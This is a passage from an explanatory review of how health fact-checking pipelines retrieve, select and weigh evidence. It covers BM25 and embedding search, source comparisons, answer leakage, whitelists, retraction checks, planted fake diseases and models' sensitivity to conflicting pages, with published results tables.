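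Neither team tested whether the new wording changed a verdict, but there is good evidence that the pages a search finds can change it. Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, in *Evaluating search engines and large language models for answering health questions* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), gave five language models three Google passages for each of 150 TREC questions. The models hardly ever failed when all three passages contained the right answer, but their accuracy dropped sharply when none did, especially on the 2020 and 2021 questions.

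A pipeline might also spot risky queries before it searches. In *Query Harmfulness Prediction (QHP)*, Carrera, Fernández-Pichel and Losada asked GPT-4o to rate health queries for qualities such as ambiguity, polarisation and likely misinformation. On the 2022 questions, the ratings correlated at 0.28 to 0.45 with the harmful score of a keyword search. These correlations are strong enough to flag some queries for rewriting, but too weak to show that a query is safe.

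### Keyword search and embedding search

Keyword search ranks texts by the query words they contain. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each query word *t* in a document *D*:

score = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| / average length))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the document and |D| is the document's length. The setting k₁ limits how much repetition counts, and b controls the penalty for long documents. IDF, or inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. It equals log((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 20 million abstracts, a word found in 20,000 of them has a weight of about 6.9 and a word found in two million has a weight of about 2.2, so a drug's name counts for much more than "treatment".

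Embedding search compares texts by meaning. A model turns the query and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The search returns the documents whose vectors have the smallest angle to the query's vector. It can match "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction", which BM25 can't do unless the document contains both terms.

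Embedding search can return studies that resemble the claim but address a different question. *Comparing Knowledge Sources for Open-Domain Scientific Claim Verification* (Vladika and Matthes, 2024) gives the example of a claim that capsaicin heat patches help with neck pain. BM25 found a trial on neck pain that showed no benefit over a placebo. Embedding search found trials of a capsaicin patch for a different kind of pain, and the judge wrongly answered "supported". When the pipeline searched PubMed, verdicts based on BM25 had higher precision on all four of the paper's test sets, while those based on embedding search had higher F1 on three. BM25 had higher F1 on the fourth, a set of tweets, possibly because their irrelevant chatter distorted the vectors.

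Many systems combine the two approaches. They can run both searches and merge the lists, or run a fast keyword search and then a slower reranker. Pradeep and Lin's system took the first 1,000 pages from BM25 and reranked them. The second design takes less computation, but the reranker can't recover a page that the keyword search missed.

The number of results that reach the judge is usually small:

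- Vladika and Matthes tried values between one and 20 and settled on ten documents, from which they took the ten best sentences.
- Barone and colleagues retrieved 20 results and kept at most three pieces of evidence.
- Quelle and Bovet (2024), in *The perils and promises of fact-checking with large language models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ten Google previews per search. Adding the most relevant parts of the full pages did not improve the verdicts.

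### The open web, Wikipedia or PubMed

Vladika and Matthes's paper is the main early comparison of places to search. They changed only the source of the evidence between runs. To check each claim, they used DeBERTa-v3, a small model that classifies a claim against a few sentences. Besides SciFact and HealthFC, they used PubMedQA, whose claims come from PubMed abstracts, and CoVERT, a set of medical tweets. The table gives F1 scores. The last row, which is not in their paper, follows from the number of true claims in each set.

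| Evidence | SciFact | PubMedQA | HealthFC | CoVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference evidence | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.9 | 83.4 |
| PubMed, embedding search | 76.8 | 74.5 | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Wikipedia, embedding search | 75.4 | 73.2 | 76.5 | 82.5 |
| Google previews | 82.7 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 72.3 |
| None, always answering "supported" | 79.4 | 76.6 | 76.4 | 85.7 |

Vladika and Matthes concluded that Wikipedia suits everyday health questions and PubMed suits specialised ones. They plausibly attribute Wikipedia's advantage on everyday questions to its encouraging editors to cite systematic reviews, whereas a PubMed search often returns single studies that disagree with the consensus. On whether regular vitamin C prevents colds, the Wikipedia text cited a Cochrane review that found no effect on how often people catch them. The PubMed text covered the length and severity of colds instead, and led to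 the wrong verdict.

The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion. The F1 used here measures only how well the judge finds true claims, so a program that always answers "supported" does about as well as the best search on HealthFC and better than any of them on CoVERT. Precision and recall imply that the judge rejected about 84 of HealthFC's 125 false claims with the reference evidence, 25 with Wikipedia, 23 with PubMed and 12 with Google. Having to search therefore hurt performance much more than the F1 scores suggest, and Wikipedia and PubMed barely differed on this measure.

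Newer models have narrowed the gap between sources. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (Wang, Ma and Ni, 2026) compared search agents, in which a language model decides what to search for and when to stop. With GPT-5.2, an agent using Google was right on 82.7% of SciFact claims and 74.0% of HealthFC claims, while a simple agent using PubMed was right on 78.0% and 71.0%. The comparison somewhat favours Google because its agent had to answer true or false, whereas the PubMed agent could abstain after its last search, which was never the correct answer in this test. Restricting the search to PubMed shows little sign of making verdicts more accurate, but it gives readers research abstracts to check instead of web pages of unknown quality.

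### Search engines and language models on 150 health questions

Fernández-Pichel and colleagues also compared searching with answering from memory. For each of the 150 TREC questions, they collected the first 20 results from Google, Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo and used GPT-3 to judge whether each page answered yes, no or neither. Between 50% and 70% of results gave the right answer. Most of the others gave no clear answer, and among pages that did, 80–90% were right. The four engines did not differ significantly, and results near the bottom of the list were about as accurate as those near the top.

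Seven language models released between 2022 and 2024 answered about 80% of the questions correctly without searching. Comparing them with web pages favours the models, because they had to answer yes or no, while a page without an answer counted as a failure. Their accuracy also varied with the prompt and the questions. Even with the best prompt, GPT-4 scored only 68% on the 2021 set.

Adding a Google passage helped the weakest models most. An early version of GPT-3 rose from 36% to over 70% on the 2021 questions. On the 2020 questions, all about COVID-19, four of the five models did worse with a passage. Each set had only 50 questions, and few of these differences were statistically significant.

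Search results were also less accurate on the few questions that every model got wrong. Between 4% and 23% of the first ten results were right for those questions, compared with 50–60% across all questions. Web search may not fill the gaps in a model's knowledge, since a subject with few good web pages is probably also scarce in the training data.

### Does repeated searching pay?

In Vladika and colleagues' step-by-step system, the model decides after each follow-up question whether it has enough evidence. With GPT-4o mini, the system beat the best F1 score from the 2024 comparison by 4.9 points on SciFact, 3.4 on CoVERT and 4.3 on HealthFC. The HealthFC gain came from a run in which the model answered its own questions from memory; with web search, the gain was 3.1 points. GPT-4o mini is also a much stronger judge than DeBERTa, so repeated searching explains only part of the improvement,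 perhaps a small part.

With web search, the system rejected about 52 of HealthFC's 125 false claims, twice as many as the 2024 pipeline did with Wikipedia.

Vladika and colleagues also had the model write each claim as a formal relation, such as Treats(aspirin, headache), before it wrote its questions. With web search, this raised the HealthFC score from 79.6 to 81.2 but lowered the CoVERT score from 85.9 to 77.9. The model often turned tweets into relations too vague to search for, such as Has(Person, Covid).

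Wang and colleagues' more recent BioCheck Agent searches PubMed up to five times and reads the titles and abstracts of up to five papers each time. It has instructions to drop conditions from the query if it finds too little, to reuse synonyms from the abstracts it has read, and to look for contrary evidence if all the evidence so far points one way. It then writes a report with the evidence on each side and a verdict.

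The team used reinforcement learning to train a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, to do this. The model attempted each claim several times, and training made it more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored above average. An attempt earned points for the right verdict, for using AND or OR in its queries, and for finding abstracts that clearly supported or refuted the claim. It lost points for inventing papers or quotations. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

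| Method | GPT-5.2, SciFact | GPT-5.2, HealthFC | Qwen, SciFact | Qwen, HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.5 | 60.9 | 59.2 | 50.2 |
| CER (modified), one PubMed search | 78.5 | 54.1 | 75.9 | 52.6 |
| Agent with up to five Google searches | 82.7 | 74.0 | 81.2 | 71.9 |
| BioCheck, untrained | 81.2 | 72.5 | 80.1 | 70.3 |
| BioCheck, trained | – | – | 90.1 | 77.4 |

The trained 4-billion-parameter model beat the much larger GPT-5.2 on both test sets. Rewarding good evidence as well as correct verdicts seems to have helped it handle new kinds of claims. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the verdict, accuracy was almost as high on SciFact (89.0%), the source of the training claims, but only 72.2% on HealthFC.

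The table gives less clear evidence that searching several times helps. The untrained agents beat the single search by 18 to 20 points on HealthFC, but they also wrote their own queries, while CER used the claim verbatim. The model without search could also answer "not enough information", which was never correct in this test, so its low accuracy partly reflects abstentions. The same may be true of CER. Wang and colleagues did not test the same agent with one search and with five, which would have shown whether the extra searches helped.

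Results on other subjects are mixed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) used general claims from *AVeriTeC* and found that an agent that searched repeatedly did better than a single search, but still scored far lower than was possible with reference evidence. Another test of extra search rounds found no clear gain. More searching also can't help a judge that misreads complete evidence, an error that *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) found in dozens of verdicts. A second search makes most sense when the first has returned nothing on the claim's outcome or patient group. If the first has already found good reviews, four more rounds are likely to add cost and distracting results.

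### What a search can miss

Search results can fail to answer even common questions. In Fernández-Pichel and colleagues' test, the page at any given rank failed to answer 15 to 20 of every 50 questions on average. A judge that reads only one or two pages will often find no answer, and should then abstain.

One-sided results are harder to notice, because the packet looks complete. When Vladika and Matthes searched PubMed on whether ginkgo relieves tinnitus (ringing in the ears), they retrieved a 1998 abstract that described ginkgo as a treatment. The judge answered "supported", although systematic reviews had found no evidence of a benefit. BioCheck's instruction to look for contrary evidence is a sensible precaution. A simpler pipeline can get some of the same protection by always adding one query for reviews and one for negative results.

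A search can also miss recent work if it uses a stored copy of a database. Vladika and Matthes searched a 2022 copy of PubMed and a May 2023 copy of Wikipedia. For the vitamin D claim, a copy from March 2021 would lack most of the trials in later meta-analyses. BioCheck avoids this problem by querying the live database.

Even a current database has gaps. Vladika and Matthes removed papers that were not in English or had no complete abstract, which reduced PubMed from 33.4 million entries to 20.6 million. CER and BioCheck use only abstracts, so they miss results reported only in the full paper, as those for a particular dose or age group often are. PubMed searches also often fail to find the paper a claim came from.

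### When the search finds the answer to the test

If a search during a test returns a published fact-check of the claim, the pipeline can copy the verdict without weighing any evidence. This problem, which researchers call answer leakage, makes the pipeline's score overstate how well it would handle a new claim. Outside tests, a published fact-check is useful to someone who wants to know whether the claim is true.

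In the 2024 comparison, Google previews scored higher than the reference evidence on PubMedQA, 78.5 to 77.3, and almost equalled it on SciFact. Vladika and Matthes traced this to the fact that both datasets take their claims from sentences in PubMed abstracts, and Google could find the exact sentences. The Google scores on HealthFC and CoVERT, whose claims came from the public, are more realistic.

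*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of leakage. In the mildest, the search results include pages that name the test or its question numbers. In the next, the agent finds the question's source article, which narrows the search. In the worst, it finds the answer.

The usual defence against leakage is to block known fact-checking sites. Quelle and Bovet tested their agents on claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, and removed every fact-checking site in their dataset from the Google results. This reduces leakage, but it wouldn't catch a newspaper article that repeats a fact-checker's conclusion. Testing on claims too new to have been fact-checked is safer, but then someone has to produce the reference labels.

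Leakage can also lower a score. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* (2024) describes a pipeline that found articles from the fact-checking sites PolitiFact and Factcheck.org in AVeriTeC's stored evidence. The pipeline took the correct verdicts from these articles, but annotators had often labelled the same claims "not enough evidence", so those verdicts were scored as errors.

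## Selecting articles and judging their sources

A search can return hundreds of texts, but only a small share are fit for use, and the judge usually reads ten or fewer. The selection step has to check separately whether each text is on topic, whether it is trustworthy, and whether it addresses the specific claim. If the claim is that vitamin D cures COVID-19, a page selling vitamin D as a cure is on topic but not trustworthy. A good trial of vitamin D for preventing infection is trustworthy, but it doesn't address the claim because it concerns people who are not ill.

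| Question | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text on the topic? | Reranking by similarity to the claim | Wrong patients, false content |
| Does it concern the same patients, dose and outcome? | A language model compares the details of the claim and the study | Poor study quality |
| Is it trustworthy? | Lists of approved sites, study type, date, retraction status | A good study of a different question |

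### Reranking by relevance

Many rerankers are cross-encoders, models that take the claim and one text together and output a relevance score. This is slower than embedding search but compares the two texts more closely. *AIC CTU system at AVeriTeC* describes a 2024 pipeline that used embeddings for speed. It started with about 1,000 stored web documents per claim and narrowed them as follows:

1. The program cuts each document into chunks of up to 2,048 characters and keeps the neighbouring text with each chunk for context.
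2. A keyword search drops the chunks that share few words with the claim, leaving at most 2,000 in the final test.
3. An embedding search picks the 40 chunks closest in meaning to the claim.
4. A formula called maximal marginal relevance chooses ten of the 40, one at a time, and penalises repetition.

The formula is:

score = 0.75 × similarity to the claim − 0.25 × similarity to the closest text already chosen

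Suppose the program has already chosen a news report about a vitamin D trial. A second report on the same trial has a similarity of 0.80 to the claim and 0.96 to the first report, so it scores 0.36. A report on a different trial has a similarity of 0.72 to the claim and 0.40 to the first report, so it scores 0.44 and the program chooses it instead.

The penalty is useful for news, where extra copies of one agency report add nothing, but it could distort medical evidence. If nine trials found no benefit and their reports use similar wording, the formula will tend to drop some of them in favour of a tenth that reports a cure.

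### Matching the patients, dose and outcome

Similarity scores can't reliably separate studies of treatment from studies of prevention. A language model can do better if it first fills in the PICO frame for the claim and for each study, then compares the claim's frame with each study's.

The match shouldn't be too strict. For the claim about a fever gone within a day, requiring an exact match would probably leave the judge with no studies to assess. A sensible compromise is to remove studies of a different question, such as prevention, and keep those that differ in age group or dose, noting the difference.

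Study type and date are easier to check. PubMed labels many records as randomised trials or systematic reviews, so a program can filter on these labels without a language model. The label describes only the design, so a badly run trial gets the same label as a good one. Dates also need some care. For example, a pipeline that prefers Cochrane reviews could choose the small 2021 review of vitamin D over the larger ones that followed.

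### What a whitelist gains and costs

A whitelist restricts the search to a fixed list of sites. *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting* (Masanneck, Epping and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affected answers to 130 neurology questions, half of which asked for facts and half of which described a patient. On March 18, 2025, the team tested three versions of Perplexity, a search service that writes answers with a language model. Each version answered every question four times using the open web and four times using only two sites, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Two neurologists marked each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced it.

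| System | Correct, open web | Correct, whitelist |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar (built on Llama 3.3 70B) | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro (same model, longer input) | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro (built on DeepSeek-R1) | 81% | 89% |

The whitelist cut Sonar's wrong answers by about a third. For the two stronger systems, it mostly turned inaccurate answers into correct ones and barely changed the number of wrong answers. When Sonar's answers cited at least one news site, blog or general health portal, their odds of a better mark were half as high. The effect was not significant for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, so stronger models may be better at ignoring weak sources.

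The study could not measure how much the whitelist reduced coverage, because the questions came from the Academy's own guidelines and the two permitted sites almost always had the answer. On other questions, a search limited to those sites might find nothing. The design probably also inflated the gain, since an answer counted as correct if it agreed with those guidelines.

Masanneck and colleagues argue that most of the improvement came from using authoritative sources in general, not these two sites in particular. They cite OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches only medical literature, which answered 82% of the questions correctly. But the two stronger Perplexity systems scored about the same on the open web, and six or seven points higher with the whitelist. These results fit the opposite explanation at least as well, that much of the gain came from searching the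 sites that the questions were written from.

For a general health checker, a fixed list of approved sites would have to cover every speciality and would still exclude good hospital pages and new journals. Masanneck and colleagues propose a first step that picks the permitted sites for each question, but have not tested it. Until someone does, ranking approved sites higher seems safer than excluding all others.

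### Asking a model whether a site is reliable

A language model can rate sites that no list covers. *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) compared six models' ratings of 2,286 English-language news sites with those of NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites against set criteria. Given each site's homepage, the models flagged 85% to 97% of the sites that NewsGuard considered unreliable, but some also flagged many that it considered reliable (32% for GPT-4o mini and 35% for Llama 4 Maverick).

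Two of the models did almost as well without seeing the homepage. From the domain name alone, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached an F1 score of 0.78, compared with 0.86 when it had the page. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 without the page and 0.79 with it. Giving every site the same label would score at most 0.68, so the models' ratings did reflect some information about the sites, but much of it was memorized in training. That makes the ratings unreliable for sites that are new or have changed owners since the model was trained.

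The models also gave keywords to explain their ratings. "Vaccines" appeared mainly in the explanations for unreliable sites, presumably because false stories about vaccines are common in training data. A health checker that rates sites this way might mark down a good page because of its subject. Loru and colleagues tested news sites, using models that have since been replaced, so the exact error rates may not apply to current health checkers.

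Search-connected assistants seldom cite sites with a known bad reputation. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) gave four assistants 100 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, 20 of them about health. The team looked up the cited sites in Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates about 8,000 sites, and added its own categories for government sites, research, social media and known disinformation sites. On the health claims, at most 1.3% of the rated sources had low credibility. The share with high credibility ranged from 77% for GPT-5 to 92% for Perplexity. GPT-5's share was 95% when it used its slower "thinking" mode and 75% when it did not.

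These figures are probably too favorable. Fact-checking sites supplied about a quarter of the sources that GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited, and those sites would not yet have covered a new claim. The team also left out unrated sites, which would include those of most small clinics and online shops.

### Clinics that sell the treatment

One study did count how often chatbots link to businesses that sell treatments. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) summarises the work, which Jeremy Snyder's team published in the BMJ journal *Connections Digital Health & AI*. The team asked six chatbots questions such as "Can stem cells cure Alzheimer's disease?" and "Are stem cells good for autism?", with searches from London, Montreal, New York, Paris and Toronto. The 540 queries produced 5,025 links, of which 23.4% led to these businesses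 and 3.7% to government and other public institutions.

| Chatbot | Links to for-profit medical providers |
|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six systems could draw on the same web, so the differences probably come mostly from how each one searches and selects. Ranking pages by relevance favours sellers, because a clinic's page is often more closely about "stem cells for autism" than any research paper is. About 17% of the for-profit links went to clinics offering applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for people with autism that the team had not asked about. The team believes these clinics created stem cell pages only to appear in searches.

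When a chatbot's answer links to a clinic that sells a treatment, a business with a financial interest has supplied part of the evidence, even though the answer may warn against the treatment. A pipeline can reduce the risk of relying on such evidence by checking whether each page's owner sells what the claim recommends, which is easier to determine than whether the page is reliable.

Earlier research had suggested that chatbots were safer than search engines. *Using A Google Web Search Analysis to Assess the Utility of ChatGPT*, from 2023, found that ChatGPT's answers about stem cell therapy drew mostly on academic and government sources, while Google's results included more commercial pages and social media. The two studies used different questions and methods, but a chatbot that searches the live web can retrieve the same commercial pages as any search engine.

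### How Google's summaries choose their sources

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, compared two ways of selecting pages for the same question. They sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and recorded the first five ordinary results and the pages cited in the AI Overview, the summary that Google's Gemini model writes above the results. The overviews cited 8.5 pages on average when they cited any, but included only 44% of the top five results. They cited more commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and fewer academic health systems and government services.

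The cited pages scored lower than the ordinary results on four of six quality criteria, including disclosing funding and having an identifiable expert author. The differences were small, at most 0.19 standard deviations. They may partly reflect how the comparison was set up, because the overviews cited more pages per question and the ordinary results were only Google's top five.

The quality of the cited pages was barely related to the quality of the overviews. GPT-4.1 graded the overviews against lists of points that physicians had written for each question. These grades correlated at 0.10 with page scores on one set of criteria and −0.05 with scores on the other. Overviews without citations scored about the same (40%) as those with them (39%). Agnoli and colleagues offer several possible reasons, including that Gemini answers largely from memory or finds citations after writing the text.

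Agnoli and colleagues also estimated, after correcting for errors in their automatic checker, that the cited pages supported only 57% of the statements that cited them (confidence interval 45% to 69%). One overview included advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. A fact-checking pipeline therefore needs to record which passage supports each statement, in addition to listing respectable sources.

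### Whether models notice impossible statistics

A page from a respectable source can still contain impossible figures. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested whether six language models take this into account when they combine sources. Each model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity, such as how common a disease is, and then gave its own estimate. The researchers varied how one dissenting source presented its figure: alone, with a description of a sound method and valid statistics, or with a description of the same method and impossible statistics.

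They measured the dissenter's influence like this:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (dissenter's figure − average of the others)

An influence of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it followed the dissenter. In one thread about customer retention, the other sources put the rate at about 82%, while the dissenter gave 49%, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.97% to 49.03%. The scenario's sample of 2,400 customers would give an interval about four points wide, not 0.06. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still estimated 52–55%, an influence of 0.8 to 0.9.

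The table shows the dissenter's average influence when no other source agreed with it. The last two columns are for a test in which the prompt listed the exact statistical errors to look for.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible, with checklist | Valid, with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
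| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

Without the checklist, impossible statistics persuaded the models nearly as much as valid ones. The checklist widened the gap for all six models, and GPT-5.4 kept most of its trust in the valid statistics. These results are somewhat more encouraging than Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that prompting only makes models sceptical of everything. But the developers of a real pipeline would not know in advance which errors to list.

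The models were much better at finding the flaw when they saw the source alone. In the public health scenario, five of the six identified the specific problem, an implausibly high correlation, in 75% to 97% of cases, while GPT-5.4 did so in 20%. When the same source appeared in a thread, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the figure in 1% to 6% of cases. A pipeline should therefore check each study separately before combining them. The test used invented workplace messages, though, and nobody has shown the same gap for research abstracts.

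When models check studies one at a time, they find fault with almost everything. All six models also criticised every valid claim they were shown alone. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models whether published articles contained clear errors in their methods. For 5,000 articles from the journal *Healthcare*, GPT OSS 120B answered yes in 94% of cases and Gemma 3 27B in 99%. A general request to find errors is therefore useless as a filter. Narrow checks work better, and an ordinary program can do some of them, such as calculating whether a confidence interval fits the sample size.

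### Retracted papers

Journals retract, or withdraw, published papers, often because of serious errors or fraud. A retracted paper usually stays online, and old copies have no warning. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) searched for retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of research papers used to train language models. It estimates that peS2o includes about 48% of the retracted health and biology papers it looked for. For 79% of a sample of the retracted papers in peS2o, the collection did not mention the retraction anywhere.

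Models don't reliably remember retractions. Thelwall gave three offline models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of public attention, and the models said that 82% to 88% of them had not been retracted. They would presumably miss even more retractions among less famous papers. When the models read the full text of sound articles, they wrongly called them retracted in only about one in 1,000 answers.

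Tools with web access make the same mistake less often, but still too often for medical use. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, a summary of the paper, whether a journal had retracted it, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five requests correctly for eight of the 15 papers. Three tools made for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did so for none. In the topic overviews, Microsoft Copilot presented two of the 15 papers without a warning, and SciSpace presented eight. The research tools may have done poorly because their makers update the databases too rarely.

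A chatbot may use few retracted papers because it fails to find them rather than because it is cautious. *AI misuse of retracted literature* asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted stem cell papers. ChatGPT-4o based 74 answers on retracted papers, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek based one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying the paper a question referred to, so DeepSeek may have failed to find the papers.

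Retracted papers are one of the few selection problems with an easy and reliable solution. A pipeline can look up each paper in OpenAlex, a free database of research papers, before passing it to the judge. In a random sample of 400 retracted papers, *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* found 397 in OpenAlex, 392 of them flagged as retracted. The lookup won't catch a sound-looking review that includes a retracted trial. Just over half of the sampled papers had at least one citation from a year or more after their retraction, though some of those citations may have been critical.

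### Planted falsehoods

Researchers at Gothenburg University invented an eye disease, "bixonimania", and published fake papers about it. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot repeated the false information to users. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* dates one of Copilot's answers to April 2024. These reports don't establish how often chatbots repeated the false information, and newer models may behave differently.

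Human reviewers also missed the falsehood. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India cited the fake papers as real in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a filter that accepted only peer-reviewed articles would have accepted this one. For an unfamiliar disease or treatment, a safer rule is to require at least two independent sources, and to count two articles as one source if they cite the same preprint.

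On the available evidence, mass-published false pages are a bigger problem in politics than in health. Vykopal and colleagues counted about 130 citations of disinformation sites in answers about the war in Ukraine, roughly three-quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. No one knows how many of the health pages that reach a judge were written by machines, and the text alone does not reliably show whether a page was. Checking the evidence a page cites is more useful than guessing who or what wrote it.

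### Three pages about vitamin D

Suppose a search for "high-dose vitamin D treats COVID-19" returns three pages. The first is a hypothetical shop page selling capsules under the heading "High-dose vitamin D for COVID-19". The second is the early observational study in the HealthVer dataset that linked likely vitamin D deficiency to positive COVID-19 tests. The third is the 2024 systematic review by Sartini and colleagues.

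| Selection rule | Shop page | Observational study | 2024 review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording close to the claim | Keeps, probably in first place | Keeps | Keeps |
| Same patients, dose and outcome | Keeps, if the program trusts the page's description | Removes, because it concerns catching the disease | Keeps, with a note that doses vary |
| Whitelist of journals and health agencies | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
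| Only trials and systematic reviews | Removes | Removes | Keeps |
| Published since 2023 | Keeps, if the shop page is recent | Removes | Keeps |

A retraction check would not remove the shop page, because databases of research papers don't list it.

The pipeline should remove sellers and retracted papers while the list is still long, then compare patients and outcomes, and shorten the list last. If it first cuts the list to the ten texts closest to the claim, shop pages could fill all ten places, and a later trust filter would leave the judge with no texts. Filtering by study type alone would work here because there are many trials. For a claim that nobody has tested in a trial, the pipeline should use observational studies instead and note this for the judge.

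Even a well-chosen article can mislead if the program selects the wrong passage. In the 2024 review, the observational studies link vitamin D to far fewer deaths, but the randomised trials are inconclusive. A reranker that scores sentences by their similarity to "vitamin D treats COVID-19" may well rank the observational result higher. The program should therefore record the study type, patients and outcome with each passage in the evidence packet. For this claim, the packet should include the trial result on deaths, the 2024 finding of fewer intensive care admissions in moderate to severe cases, and a note that neither result concerns a fever at home. The program should also check for newer evidence, since at least one team keeps updating its review of vitamin D for COVID-19.

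## When the retrieved articles are wrong or contradict each other

Even a well-chosen evidence packet can contain results that seem to clash. If vitamin D has an unclear effect on deaths but reduces intensive care admissions, a judge could mistake the two findings for a contradiction. Other packets contain real contradictions, and some are consistent but wrong. Each case needs a different response, and the judge must usually work out which case applies from the texts alone.

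| Case | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is wrong | Three shop pages that call vitamin D a cure for COVID-19 | Abstain, or search again |
| Good and bad evidence are mixed | A shop page and a systematic review | Follow the review |
| Sound studies disagree | Two good trials with similar patients and doses, only one of which finds fewer deaths | Answer "conflicting evidence" |
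| Newer findings have overturned older ones | An early warning that ibuprofen worsens COVID-19, and later studies that did not confirm it | Follow the later studies |
| The evidence contradicts model memory | A trial published after the model's training, with an unexpected result | Follow the trial if it is sound |

### One right page and one wrong page

*HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) is a dataset built from the TREC health questions to test how wrong evidence affects a judge. Each of its 920 items has a yes/no question, a web page that gives the right answer and another that gives the wrong one. The items cover only 81 different questions, and the right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the items.

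In *When Evidence Conflicts* (May 2026), Han, Lan and Kilicoglu used this set to test six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4, three versions of Qwen, and Meditron3 8B, which has extra medical training. Each model answered every item under five conditions. The table shows their average accuracy and the results Zhang, Bornet and colleagues published for two OpenAI models in December 2025.

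| Pages shown | Six open models | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 80.2% | 77.5% |
| Correct page | 91.6% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Incorrect page | 42.5% | 42.3% | 64.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 83.3% | 94.5% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 78.8% | 81.1% |

The open models' accuracy rose nine points when they were given a correct page and fell 40 points when they were given an incorrect one. When the models were given both pages, reversing the page order changed from 11.4% of answers for Qwen3.5-9B to 25.2% for Phi-4. With the incorrect page first, the open models did slightly worse than a program that always answers "no".

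In one item, the question is whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The correct page recommends workouts for improving cholesterol levels, but according to the other, exercise does not lower cholesterol directly. Qwen3-8B answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when it came second, with almost 100% confidence both times.

A larger model does not necessarily avoid the problem. GPT-4o, presumably much bigger than any of the six, lost 13 points when the incorrect page came first, while Qwen3.5-9B lost only two, a drop small enough to be chance. Neither team tested the strongest current models, so developers would have to measure the effect in their own judge.

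The better position also varies, so putting the most trusted text first is not a dependable fix. Han and colleagues found that all six models did better with the correct page first, Meditron3 8B by seven points. But Zhang, Bornet and colleagues found no difference for Meditron3 8B, and slightly better results for Qwen2.5 7B with the correct page last. The two teams formatted their prompts differently, which may explain the discrepancy.

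### Calibration error

Wrong answers do less damage if the judge's confidence falls at the same time, because the pipeline can then hold back the doubtful verdicts. Expected calibration error measures how far confidence and accuracy differ. Han and colleagues took the probability that a model assigned to its answer as its confidence, sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence, and calculated:

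calibration error = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95%, but only 48 (80%) are right, a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence averages 65%, and 26 (65%) are right, so there is no gap. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

The six models had an average calibration error of 0.151 with no page and 0.057 with the correct page. When they were given both a correct and an incorrect page, the error was 0.084 with the correct one first and 0.168 with the incorrect one first. With only the incorrect page, it rose to 0.456. Since the models were right on 42.5% of these items, this implies an average confidence of roughly 88%. A pipeline that accepts confident verdicts would have accepted most of these mistakes.

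### A score for deciding when to abstain

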